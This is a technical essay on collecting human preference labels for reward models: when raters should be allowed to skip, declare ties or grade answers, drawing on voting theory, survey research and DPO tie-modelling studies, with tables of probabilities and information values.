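The value of q depends on how close the existing labels are. If all the earlier raters have reliability r and one answer leads by d labels, that answer is the better one with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − r)/r)^d). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of an 8–6 split between advisers of reliability 0.7, where the majority is right with probability 0.845. A 2–0 split would give the same probability, because only the margin matters.

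| Lead among raters of reliability 0.7 | Chance that the decision is right | Gain from one more rater of 0.7 | Gain from one rater of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% | 20 points | 40 points |
| One label | 70% | None | 20 points |
| Two labels | 84.5% | None | 5.5 points |
| Three labels | 92.7% | None | None |

If a correct decision is worth V more than a wrong one and the label costs c, the label is worth buying when V(p − q) is greater than c. If V is $10 and an expert label costs $1, the developer should consult the expert when the lead is one label, because the expected gain is $2. When the lead is two labels, the expected gain is 55 cents, which is less than the label costs.

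This rule applies only to the last label. With a lead of one, one more rater of reliability 0.7 adds nothing, but two would raise accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. A developer who stops as soon as the next label has no value may stop too early. A label that leaves one decision unchanged can also improve a reward model's scores for other answers, or help estimate the rater's reliability. And if the goal is to estimate how many people prefer A, every careful label helps, even on pairs where the majority is already clear.

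The rule is more useful to developers than to raters, who seldom see one another's labels and so don't know q. A developer can use it to decide when to stop requesting labels, which saves the work of another label before the next rater has read the answers. A rater who decides to skip may already have done most of that work.

Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, examine the case where a skip costs the developer as much as a label. If everyone answers and average reliability is μ, their bound on the number of people the developer must ask grows roughly in proportion to 1/(2μ − 1)². If only the share η of people with reliability of at least T answer, the bound grows in proportion to 1/((2T − 1)²η). In a large crowd where a fifth of people have reliability 0.9 and the rest 0.6, these terms are 9.8 and 7.8 with T set at 0.9, which suggests a saving of about a fifth. If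 only a tenth had reliability 0.9, the terms would be 14.8 and 15.6, and the saving would disappear because the developer would pay for too many skips.

Ding and Zhou conclude that their bounds show a saving only if the threshold is higher than the crowd's average reliability. McMurray's threshold of 0.71 was below the average of 0.75, but his model measures only accuracy and does not penalize abstentions.

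### Indifference and distortion

Abstention can also help when raters want different things and there is no correct answer. Then the raters who hardly care which answer wins should abstain.

Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin (2020), in *On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention*, place voters and two candidates on a line. The best candidate is the one with the smaller total distance from the voters. Distortion is the winner's total distance divided by the best candidate's, so a distortion of 1 means the best candidate won.

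In this example, the line measures how blunt an answer is, with A at 0 and B at 1. Of 100 raters, 49 want exactly A's tone and 51 want a tone just on B's side of the midpoint. If everyone votes, B wins by 51 to 49. B's total distance from the raters is about 74.5 (49 from the first group and 25.5 from the second), while A's is about 25.5, so the distortion is about 2.9. As the majority shrinks towards half, the distortion approaches 3, the worst possible value for two candidates when everyone votes.

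Ghodsi and colleagues then let voters abstain independently of one another. If a voter's distances from the candidates are d_A and d_B, the chance that they vote is

|d_A − d_B| / (d_A + d_B)

Someone whose ideal is exactly A's position always votes, and someone near the midpoint almost never does. In the example, the 51 nearly indifferent raters mostly abstain, so A wins. For the expected winner, meaning the candidate with more votes on average, the worst-case distortion falls from 3 to 1.522. That candidate may still lose a particular election. Ghodsi and colleagues show that the expected distortion is close to this bound when both candidates can expect enough votes. The bounds also hold when a single line can't represent how voters differ.

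In the example that produces 1.522, abstention still does harm because many voters who dislike both candidates don't vote, even though they have as much at stake as those who do. About 29% of voters stand exactly at A, and the other 71% stand beyond B, 0.71 from B and 1.71 from A. Each group is one unit closer to its preferred candidate than to the other. But the formula divides this difference by the sum of the two distances, which is larger for the second group because they are far from both candidates. Only 41% of them vote, so the expected vote is tied, and A can win although B's total distance from the voters is much lower.

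Developers should therefore distinguish between two reasons for skipping. A rater who finds the answers about equally good has little at stake and can skip without much loss. But if a rater finds both answers bad, they may still think one is much worse, and that label is valuable. Telling raters to skip pairs where "neither answer is acceptable" would discard such labels.

If each rater's chance of voting were proportional to the difference between their distances from the two candidates, the expected winner would always be the best candidate. When the candidates are one unit apart, a rater's two distances differ by at most one unit, so the difference can be used as the probability of voting. A's expected lead in votes then equals B's total distance from the raters minus A's, so A is expected to win whenever its total distance is lower. On average, this kind of abstention has the same effect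 as weighting votes by what is at stake. In the vote on the Pell Grant paragraph, if all 20 low-income raters voted but only a tenth of the 80 others did, the paragraph would stay by 20 votes to 8.

These results depend on large numbers of voters. With two labels per pair, chance would often decide which side's supporters took part. Labels from nearly indifferent raters are still a problem, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that its "slightly better" judgments were unstable.

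### Raters with nothing at stake

Every argument for voluntary abstention faces a serious objection. Voters in these voting models abstain because they want the group to choose well or don't care which option wins. A contractor may never use the trained model and usually never learns whether a label changed anything. A contractor paid only for completed labels earns more by guessing quickly than by skipping.

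Experiments support the theory when participants do have a stake in the outcome. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), people voted in elections that affected their payoffs. They behaved as if they understood the curse, and adjusted their votes to avoid some of it. But McMurray cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to reason this way even in a very simple setting, so having a stake may not be enough to make people vote as the theory predicts.

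When Li and colleagues can't estimate each person's reliability, they give more weight to people who answer more questions, on the grounds that honest people skip what they don't know. With an average reliability of 0.8, someone who answers three questions gets a weight of 1.95 and someone who answers one gets 1.25. However, Li and colleagues also expect some workers paid by volume to answer everything, guessing where necessary, and this method would give those workers the largest weight. They can instead discard everyone who never skips, but this also discards people who know all the answers. They switch between the two methods according to an estimate of how many guessers there are.

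Raters don't need to care about the outcome if the developer tells them when to skip. In McMurray's model, the best threshold for the group is also the best one for each voter, so a developer could calculate a threshold and put it in the instructions. For two raters with the spread of reliabilities above, the instruction would be to skip any pair on which they are less than about two-thirds sure. This would allow far more skipping than Christiano and colleagues did when they told raters to answer "can't tell" only when truly confused. Raters would still have to judge their own confidence reasonably well.

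An instruction also has little effect if skipping costs the rater money. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" and not penalising raters who choose them. Ding and Zhou argue that developers must pay for skips, because otherwise raters will guess when they have little confidence. But a rater who earns the same for skipping as for judging can skip everything, including the hard pairs they could have judged with some effort.

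## The case for requiring an answer, and what the experiments show

The main argument for forced choice is that paid skips tempt raters most on close pairs, where a careful label is also most informative about the scores.

### What a label on a close pair is worth

Let d be A's score minus B's, and let P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley–Terry chance that a careful rater chooses A. Write y = 1 if the rater chooses A and y = 0 if they choose B. The log-probability of the label is

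y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

The slope of this expression with respect to d is y − P. It measures how hard the label pushes the estimate of d up or down. At the true value of d the pushes average zero, and their variance is

P(1 − P)

This variance is the label's Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. With n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)).

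The information is greatest, at 0.25, when the answers are equally good, and falls to 0.045 when one leads by three points. A hundred careful labels therefore estimate the gap to within about 0.2 points on the even pair and 0.47 points on the lopsided one. The labels barely help to distinguish a three-point lead from a four-point lead because nearly everyone picks the leader in both cases (95% and 98%), whereas increasing the gap from zero to one point raises the chance of picking the better answer from 50% to 73%.

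The swing voter's curse does not contradict this, because it concerns a vote that decides between one pair of answers. Here each label adjusts an estimate, and learning that two answers are about equally good is useful.

Carelessness reduces the value of a forced label, however. A rater of carefulness η chooses A with probability Q = ηP + (1 − η)/2. A small change in d moves Q only η times as far as it moves P, so the information in the label becomes

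η²P²(1 − P)² / (Q(1 − Q))

On an even pair, P and Q are both one half and the formula reduces to η²/4. A rater who reads 30% of the time supplies 9% of the information that a fully careful rater would, so the developer would need about eleven of these labels to match one careful label. The loss is larger on lopsided pairs. A rater with η = 0.8 supplies 64% of a careful rater's information on an even pair but only 24% on a pair with a three-point gap, because most of the labels against the leading answer are guesses.

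A forced label is therefore better than a skip if the rater reads at least some of the time, the developer's model allows for guessing, and the label is cheap enough. A developer who ignores the guessing will estimate small gaps at about η times their true size.

### Who chooses "no opinion"?

Survey researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to offer a "don't know" response. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People were most likely to choose the option if they had little education, answered secretly instead of aloud, or put little effort into the survey. They were also more likely to choose it on later questions.

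Removing the "no opinion" option did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. Both should have fallen if the people who now had to answer were guessing. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may prevent researchers from measuring some real opinions, because it discourages people from doing the mental work of reporting them.

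Many survey organisations now leave out the "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, point out that the advice to omit it rests on face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. They asked 4,810 Americans on an online panel whether they supported eight policies. A random half saw a "don't know" option. The consent form told everyone that they could leave questions blank.

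People who saw the option gave no opinion 15% of the time. Those who could only leave a blank did so 10 times in 19,240, or 0.05%. If a developer tells raters in the instructions that they may skip but puts no skip button on the screen, the result will probably be close to a forced choice.

Offering the option made little difference to the balance of opinion. It moved support away from an even split by an average of one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The effect was larger among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the federal estate tax when the option was absent, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, as one would expect if some of them had been guessing. But the least informed people did not move as predicted on three of the eight policies, and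 with so many comparisons a few large differences could arise by chance.

Both studies can be right, because people decline to answer for different reasons. Someone who knows nothing about the estate tax won't learn about it by concentrating harder on the survey. A rater comparing two condolence notes has everything they need on the screen, so a skip is more likely to mean that they didn't want to read closely. A rater comparing two proofs may lack the knowledge to judge them, however hard they try.

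### The rule for rating Gemini

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting contractors from GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, skip prompts outside their expertise when rating its Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), the old guidelines told anyone without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to "please skip this task". The new ones read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip if much of the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

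One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also judge style, format and other qualities, according to a statement reprinted in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She added that their ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms but help the company measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the change shouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, since raters were judging only the parts they understood.

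Google's defence is reasonable if raters score each quality separately, because someone who can't follow a proof can still tell that an answer is badly laid out. The defence is much weaker if raters give one overall label, because they may then reward a wrong proof for looking neat. The formula for the careful-or-random rater understates this danger. It assumes that raters who aren't careful guess independently, but laypeople who all judge medical answers by their fluency share an error. The note about missing expertise helps if the developer uses it to reduce the label's weight or to send the prompt to a specialist.

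### Faint leans and coin flips

If a rater would call two answers a tie, the value of forcing them to choose depends on whether they follow a faint impression that one answer is better or pick at random. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry formula can be used to compare these cases.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that a judge's senses may be too dull to detect a small difference, so the judge names a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, ln ν:

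P(A better) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + ν exp(r(B)))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) exp(r(A) + r(B)) / [(exp(r(A)) + ν exp(r(B))) × (exp(r(B)) + ν exp(r(A)))]

Roger Davidson proposed the second in 1970. He wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to stay at exp(r(A))/exp(r(B)), as in the original formula, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This gives

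P(A better) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B))/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B))/2) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B))/2))

In both models, a larger ν means more ties. Two equally good answers tie half the time when ν is 3 in the Rao–Kupper model or 1 in Davidson's.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what happens if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but a forced choice makes them settle every tie at random. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula then recovers, even with unlimited data, a gap of

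d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d))]

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small. Throwing the ties away has the opposite effect under this model, because it removes the evidence that the answers were close:

| Model and true gap | A better | Tie | B better | Fitted gap if coin flips settle ties | Fitted gap if the developer drops ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
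| Rao–Kupper (ν = 3), 1 point | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Rao–Kupper (ν = 3), 3 points | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 2.54 | 3.98 |
| Davidson (ν = 1), 1 point | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Davidson (ν = 1), 3 points | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, breaking ties by coin flip halves every gap between two answers' scores, while dropping ties only loses data. Neither mistake changes which of the two answers ranks first.

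Random tie-breaking is an assumption, though. Rao and Kupper's reasoning suggests that if a judge perceives a difference too small to report, a forced choice may reveal its direction. If it does, the judge's labels follow the original Bradley–Terry formula exactly, without bias.

Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about the gap. It is the sum, over the possible responses, of the squared change in each response's probability per point of gap, divided by that probability. On an even pair with ν = 3, each answer wins with probability 1/4, and that probability changes by 3/16 per point. The probability of a tie has zero slope there, so ties add nothing to the sum. A label from a careful rater with a tie option carries 2 × (3/16)²/(1/4), or 0.281 units of information. When the rater must choose, a label carries 0.25 if the rater follows a faint lean on pairs they would have called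 ties, and 0.141 if they flip a coin on those pairs. The tie option gives more information in both cases, but only slightly more if faint leans are real.

The comparison changes if raters use the tie button to avoid reading. Suppose they read half the pairs and press "tie" on the rest. The information per response is then half of 0.281, or 0.141. Under a forced choice, raters who don't read must guess, and the information is at best 0.25η², where η is the share of pairs they read. This reaches 0.141 when η is 0.75. So on an even pair, removing the button yields more information only if it raises the share of pairs read from half to more than three quarters, and only if raters have slight preferences to report.

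### What people do with a tie button

Real people's ties mostly occur where statistical models predict. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous AI models. Ties were more common between models closer in strength, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and winning margin. Among the closest pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the smaller estimated margins, so studies that drop ties make close models look easier to tell apart than they are.

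Raters differ widely in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments about aesthetic quality, some raters never declared a tie and one did so on 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, which the study takes as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. That may be so, but these raters may also have been less able to see the differences, in which case forcing them to choose would have produced guesses.

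*SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model that separates sounds, offers more direct support for forcing a choice. Raters scored audio clips, and some protocols also asked them which of two clips they preferred, to break ties. When asked this question, raters agreed with one another more, and the scores of paired clips moved apart by about 0.15 points on average. Perhaps the question made people listen for differences they had missed. It may also have led them to exaggerate trivial differences to justify a choice, though that alone would not explain why they agreed more. Scoring both clips side by side took about two minutes per item, while a comparison without scores took one.

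### Training on ties

Many developers discard close pairs. The Llama 3 team, for instance, trained only on pairs where the rater had called one response "better" or "significantly better". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the discarded pairs could be useful by replacing the Bradley–Terry formula inside direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas. Training then widens the gap between the two answers if the pair is marked as a win, as usual, but pushes the gap towards zero if it is marked as a tie.

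The researchers constructed the tied pairs themselves. For two translation tasks, a language model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For a summarisation task, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest predicted gap for each prompt as a tie.

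Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made the trained models worse on all three tasks. This is the closest the experiment comes to a forced choice, although the winner was chosen by score rather than by a hesitant person. With either of the new formulas, models trained with the ties reached about the same peak performance as those trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model.

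On new translation pairs that were tied, a model trained with ordinary DPO on only clear pairs predicted gaps that averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2 points. It therefore often predicted a near-certain winner between nearly equal translations. Adding ties to the training data, each with a forced winner, cut the standard deviation to 4.8 points, and modeling them with the Rao–Kupper formula cut it to 1.3. Even the forced labels helped the model identify close pairs, as the information calculation predicts.

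| Training method | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties given a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

These figures come from classifying each pair as a win or a tie with the Rao–Kupper rule, and from training with the weakest of the three drift penalties that Chen and colleagues tried. Davidson's formula and its matching rule did about as well, at 73.8% overall.

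Liu, Ge and Zhu used open-source language models to mark ties in an existing preference dataset. Training on the resulting data with the Rao–Kupper formula consistently beat training with Bradley–Terry. The main limitation they acknowledge is that they had no ties from human raters, because such datasets are scarce and expensive to collect. They also looked for likely ties in HH-RLHF. In one pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running interests them while the other asks what kind of program they want. A rater had to pick a winner, but ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two responses an average of 0.0027 points apart.

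*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) makes the boldest claim for allowing ties. Its method lets labelers declare a tie when they can't reliably tell two answers apart, and splits ties into "both good" and "both bad" so that training can treat them differently. It reports that small AI models with this option provided better training labels than large models or human experts who had to choose. On this view, letting labelers declare a tie when they can't tell answers apart matters more than using more capable labelers.

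The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The labelers who declared ties were small models and the experts faced a forced choice, so the two groups differed in more than the format. Experts might do better still if they could declare ties. The main reasons to worry about giving people that option are that they might use it to protect their wages or avoid reading, and the small models had neither motive. The method also counts "I can't tell" as a tie. This is fair if the answers are nearly equal, but a layperson who can't judge between a correct proof and a wrong one would push the two proofs' scores closer together.

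Two simulations measure different sides of the trade-off. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is right, reversed or really a tie. It replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with pairs whose scores were exactly equal, and reports that the method captures these artificial ties. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates a person who ranks options and merges those whose true values are close. At the widest merging threshold, one measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.418 to 0.335 with one method and from 0.354 to 0.285 with another. Each drop is about a fifth, though the paper calls the loss moderate. The loss comes from merging options that the simulated person could have ranked.

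### Graded answers as a third way

On a graded scale, the rater still names a better answer but can call it only "slightly better". This records a faint lean without treating it as a firm preference. In the Rao–Kupper example, the scale splits the tie category into a slight lean each way, which raises the information on an even pair from 0.281 to 0.313. The maximum, if raters could report their exact impression, is 0.333. The slight leans supply only a tenth of the 0.313, so a developer should keep them but give them little weight.

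Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each response a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "same" becomes 0.5 and "worse" becomes 0, with 0.75 and 0.25 for the slight preferences. Training then minimises

−Z ln P − (1 − Z) ln(1 − P)

where P is the model's predicted chance that the first answer wins. With only 0 and 1 allowed, this is ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The theory needs one assumption, which is that on any pair the average of Z equals the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer.

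Suppose that share is 80%. With a forced choice, 80% of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so their variance is 0.16. With a "same" option, the labels can average 0.8 if 60% are 1 and 40% are 0.5, and the variance falls to 0.06. On the five-point scale, 20% could be 1 and 80% could be 0.75, for a variance of 0.01. The average is the same in each case, so unlimited data would give the same reward model, but with limited data the finer scales give less noisy labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that a finer scale never increases, and can reduce, a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on five-point labels were more accurate than those trained on three-point labels, which were more accurate than those trained on forced choices. Replacing some decisive pairs with ties, while keeping the total number of pairs fixed, also helped up to a point.

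Real raters may not satisfy the assumption. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. The summary published with the 2025 conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as its example. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% implies a gap of 1.10 points between the two answers' scores and 60% implies a gap of 0.41, so the developer's choice of percentage matters a great deal. The instruction also means that a rater with unusual tastes who follows it will report what other people want. That suits a developer who wants evidence about a community's views, but not one who wants each rater's own preference.

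There is some evidence that people use graded scales meaningfully. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded human preferences, by hiding one rater's judgment on each pair. When the other raters all favored the same answer, the hidden rater was more likely to agree with them if they favored it strongly. The audit excluded pairs on which the other raters disagreed about which answer was better, so it can't show how well the scale works on the most contested pairs.

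### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the studies that used real people measured the labels themselves, while most of those that trained models simulated the ties:

| Work | Source of the ties, skips or grades | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Krosnick and colleagues | People in household surveys | Consistency of answers |
| Elkjær and Wlezien | People on an online panel | Balance of opinion |
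| *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | Where ties occur |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Experts judging aesthetics | Agreement with the consensus |
| *SAM Audio* | People scoring audio | Agreement between raters |
| *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* | People grading chatbot answers | Agreement with a hidden rater |
| Chen and colleagues | Automatic scores | Quality of trained models |
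| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Open-source language models | Quality of trained models |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | Small AI models | Quality of trained models |
| *PLC-DPO* | Artificial pairs with equal scores | Detection of ties and quality of trained models |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Labels generated from known probabilities | Accuracy of reward models |
| *Bayesian Deck-of-cards* | A simulated decision-maker | Accuracy of rankings |

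Huang and colleagues nearly fill the gap, since their reliability method allows ties in labels from real raters, but it drops the tied pairs before training. Simulated ties are also the most favorable kind, because they occur only when two answers have similar scores, never because a rater wants to finish early.

A single answer option can cover judgments that mean different things. In a human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The last option combines pairs where a competent rater has judged both answers wrong with pairs that nobody could judge reliably. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between ties and disagreement. If ten raters all declare a tie, they are all indifferent between the answers, whereas five firm votes for each answer show that the raters' values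 conflict. A forced choice would probably produce a roughly even split in both cases.

A developer could compare the formats by randomly assigning raters to a forced choice, a tie option or a graded scale, with the same pay and pairs for each group. The developer could then train a reward model on each set of labels and test all three models on pairs judged by trusted experts to see which format produces the best model for the money. Asking raters to judge some pairs twice would help show whether the forced choice made them read more carefully or only guess more often.

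## Who takes part when participation is costly

Developers also collect labels from users they don't pay. A chatbot user may click thumbs-up under an answer, and a visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for one of two answers. Rating takes some effort, and users decide for themselves whether to do it. Economists have long studied the same decision in elections, asking who votes and whether the outcome matches what the whole electorate would have chosen.

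### The calculus of voting

Anthony Downs set out the economic view of turnout in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook developed it in 1968. On this view, a person votes if

chance of being pivotal × benefit of winning + sense of duty ≥ cost of voting

The cost includes the effort of becoming informed. Suppose 100 other people vote, each equally likely to choose either option. They tie 8% of the time. One more vote then turns a coin flip into a win, so it changes the outcome 4% of the time. If winning is worth $10 to the voter, the vote is worth 40 cents. The chance shrinks as the group grows, and it shrinks far faster if one option is ahead:

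| Other voters | Chance of being pivotal if each is equally likely to choose either option | Chance if each has a 55% chance of choosing the same option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.008% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | Less than one in a trillion trillion |

As people drop out, each remaining voter is more likely to decide the outcome, so turnout falls to a low level but not to zero. Suppose an evenly split group feels no duty to vote, and its members' costs are spread evenly between zero and the full benefit of winning. About 54 people in a group of a thousand would vote (5.4%), and about 5,400 in a group of a million (0.54%). If everyone's cost were at least 1% of the benefit, the number of voters would stop growing at about 1,600, however large the group.

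Real turnout is much higher. Meir and Ghalme cite turnout of 52% to 62% in US presidential elections over about 90 years. But people do respond to the cost of voting and to how close the election is. In *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, Krasa and Polborn (2009) cite a review in which the margin of victory significantly predicted turnout in 35 of 49 analyses. They also note that Australia made voting compulsory in 1924, after turnout fell below 60%. A fine of only $15 now helps keep it above 90%.

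### How a minority with lower costs can win

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. Voting costs nothing for B's supporters and for one in six of A's supporters. The costs for A's other supporters are spread evenly between zero and the full benefit of winning. If everyone voted, A would win by 60 to 40. But if the group is very large and people correctly judge their chance of being pivotal, almost nobody with a positive cost votes, and B wins by 40 to 10.

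The difference in costs can be much smaller. Krasa and Polborn consider a large electorate in which the lowest voting cost among A's supporters is 1% of the benefit and the lowest among B's is 1.5%. On average, about 17 people vote for A and between seven and eight vote for B, so A wins about 97.5% of the time. These figures don't depend on how many people prefer each option, so A would be just as likely to win if only a tenth of the population supported it.

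### When the majority still wins

Meir and Ghalme ask how much of Condorcet's jury theorem still holds when people abstain because voting is costly. They keep the rule that people vote when the expected benefit covers the cost, but allow them to misjudge their chance of being pivotal.

In this model, people form a shared estimate of that chance from the expected number of voters and the expected margin. A person votes if their cost, minus any sense of duty and expressed as a fraction of the benefit, is at or below the estimate. The group is in equilibrium when the resulting turnout leads people back to the same estimate.

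Meir and Ghalme call pivotality strongly vanishing if people's estimates of their chance of deciding the vote fall to zero as the number of voters grows, even when they expect a tie. Correct estimates behave this way. Turnout then shrinks towards the people who have no cost of voting, and the option with more supporters among them wins. Under weakly vanishing pivotality, the estimates still fall to zero for any fixed winning margin, but people who expect an exact tie think they have some real chance of deciding it, however many voters there are.

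Weakly vanishing pivotality allows high turnout, but only in nearly tied elections. In the example above, suppose people vote if their cost is at most 0.6. A then gets the 10% of the population who support it and have no cost, plus 0.6 × 50%, for a total of 40%, the same as B. If the cutoff were well away from 0.6, one option would have a clear lead, and in a large group hardly anyone would feel pivotal. High turnout is therefore possible only when the cutoff is very close to 0.6, where about 80% of people vote.

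One equilibrium has a cutoff slightly above 0.6, with A slightly ahead, and it is stable. If a few of A's supporters drop out, the race tightens, the others see their votes as more likely to decide the outcome, and turnout recovers. Another equilibrium has a cutoff slightly below 0.6, with B just ahead, but it is unstable. If a few more of A's supporters vote, the race tightens and still more join them. The equilibrium in which only people with no cost vote is also still possible, and it is stable. So if everyone expects B to win easily, A's supporters may stay home and B will win.

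A is not guaranteed to win even in the stable equilibrium with high turnout. With n voters and an expected margin m (the lead as a share of the votes), A's expected lead is mn votes, while random variation shifts the result by about √n votes. A's probability of winning depends on the ratio of the two, m√n. Meir and Ghalme prove that this probability approaches one if the margin shrinks more slowly than 1/√N as the population N grows. If the margin shrinks at exactly that rate, the probability settles between one half and one. If it shrinks faster, the probability approaches one half.

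In the worked example, people estimate their chance of being pivotal as 1/(m√n), where n is the number of votes cast and m is A's expected lead as a share of those votes. This estimate has to equal the cutoff of 0.6, so m√n is about 1.67 and A wins 95.2% of the time in a very large population. In a population of a million, about 800,000 people would vote and A would lead by only about 1,500 votes.

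The theorem favors whichever option leads just above the tie point. In this example that is the majority's choice, but it need not be if the two sides' costs follow a more complicated pattern. The example also requires people to act as if their vote had a 60% chance of deciding the outcome. Meir and Ghalme cite a field experiment by Alan Gerber and others in which people substantially overestimated the chance of a close result, but hardly anyone can believe they have a 60% chance of deciding a vote among a million people.

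Altruism is a more plausible explanation. If people count the benefit to everyone affected, the value they place on winning grows in proportion to the population. This satisfies Meir and Ghalme's condition, which requires only growth faster than √N. *Altruism and Voting* (Evren, 2012) also finds that altruistic voters can keep turnout substantial in arbitrarily large electorates. A volunteer who rates answers to improve a chatbot for millions of users may reason similarly.

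### Should people have to vote?

In *Costly Voting*, Börgers (2001) argued against compulsory voting. Suppose two people want opposite outcomes and a coin flip settles ties. Voting raises each person's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the other does. If voting costs each of them less than half the benefit of winning, both vote, and a coin flip decides the outcome just as if both had stayed home. Neither takes into account that their vote reduces the value of the other's. Börgers showed that in an evenly split population, voluntary turnout is already too high and compulsion makes things worse.

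Krasa and Polborn accept this for evenly split populations, but argue that it rarely holds otherwise. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and costs are distributed the same way on both sides. A's supporters turn out at a lower rate because they are more tempted to leave voting to others, so more than 60% of the people who stay home prefer A. Most of those people benefit when an extra vote for A changes the outcome. If everyone's cost is above some minimum, voluntary voting in a very large group gives each option a 50% chance of winning, even if 90% of people prefer one of them.

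One proposed remedy is to pay voters slightly more than the lowest cost of voting. If costs are spread evenly between 1% and 5% of the benefit, a payment of 1.04% of the benefit persuades one person in a hundred to vote. In a population of a million, that is 10,000 voters, enough to identify a 60% majority almost every time. Payments are less useful in small groups. With 20 people and the same range of costs, everyone already votes when opinion is evenly split, and near a 60–40 split a payment does slight harm.

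Payments can also backfire if costs differ between the two sides. In another of Krasa and Polborn's examples, costs range from 1% to 2% of the benefit for A's supporters and from 1.5% to 2.5% for B's. A payment of 1.8% would draw 80% of A's supporters but only 30% of B's, so A would win even with 40% support. The best payment in this example is about 2.48%, which would draw all of A's supporters and 98% of B's. A developer who offers volunteers a small reward could likewise attract mainly those who find rating easy.

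In *Voluntary Voting*, Krishna and Morgan (2009) defend voluntary voting when everyone wants the same outcome but has different information. In their opening example, three people choose between A and B. If A is better, everyone sees evidence for A. If B is better, each person sees evidence for B more than half the time and evidence for A otherwise. Suppose all three must vote and the other two follow their evidence. The vote of someone with evidence for A changes the result only if the other two disagree, so one of them must have seen evidence for B. That happens only when B is better, so a rational voter ignores their own evidence and votes for B.

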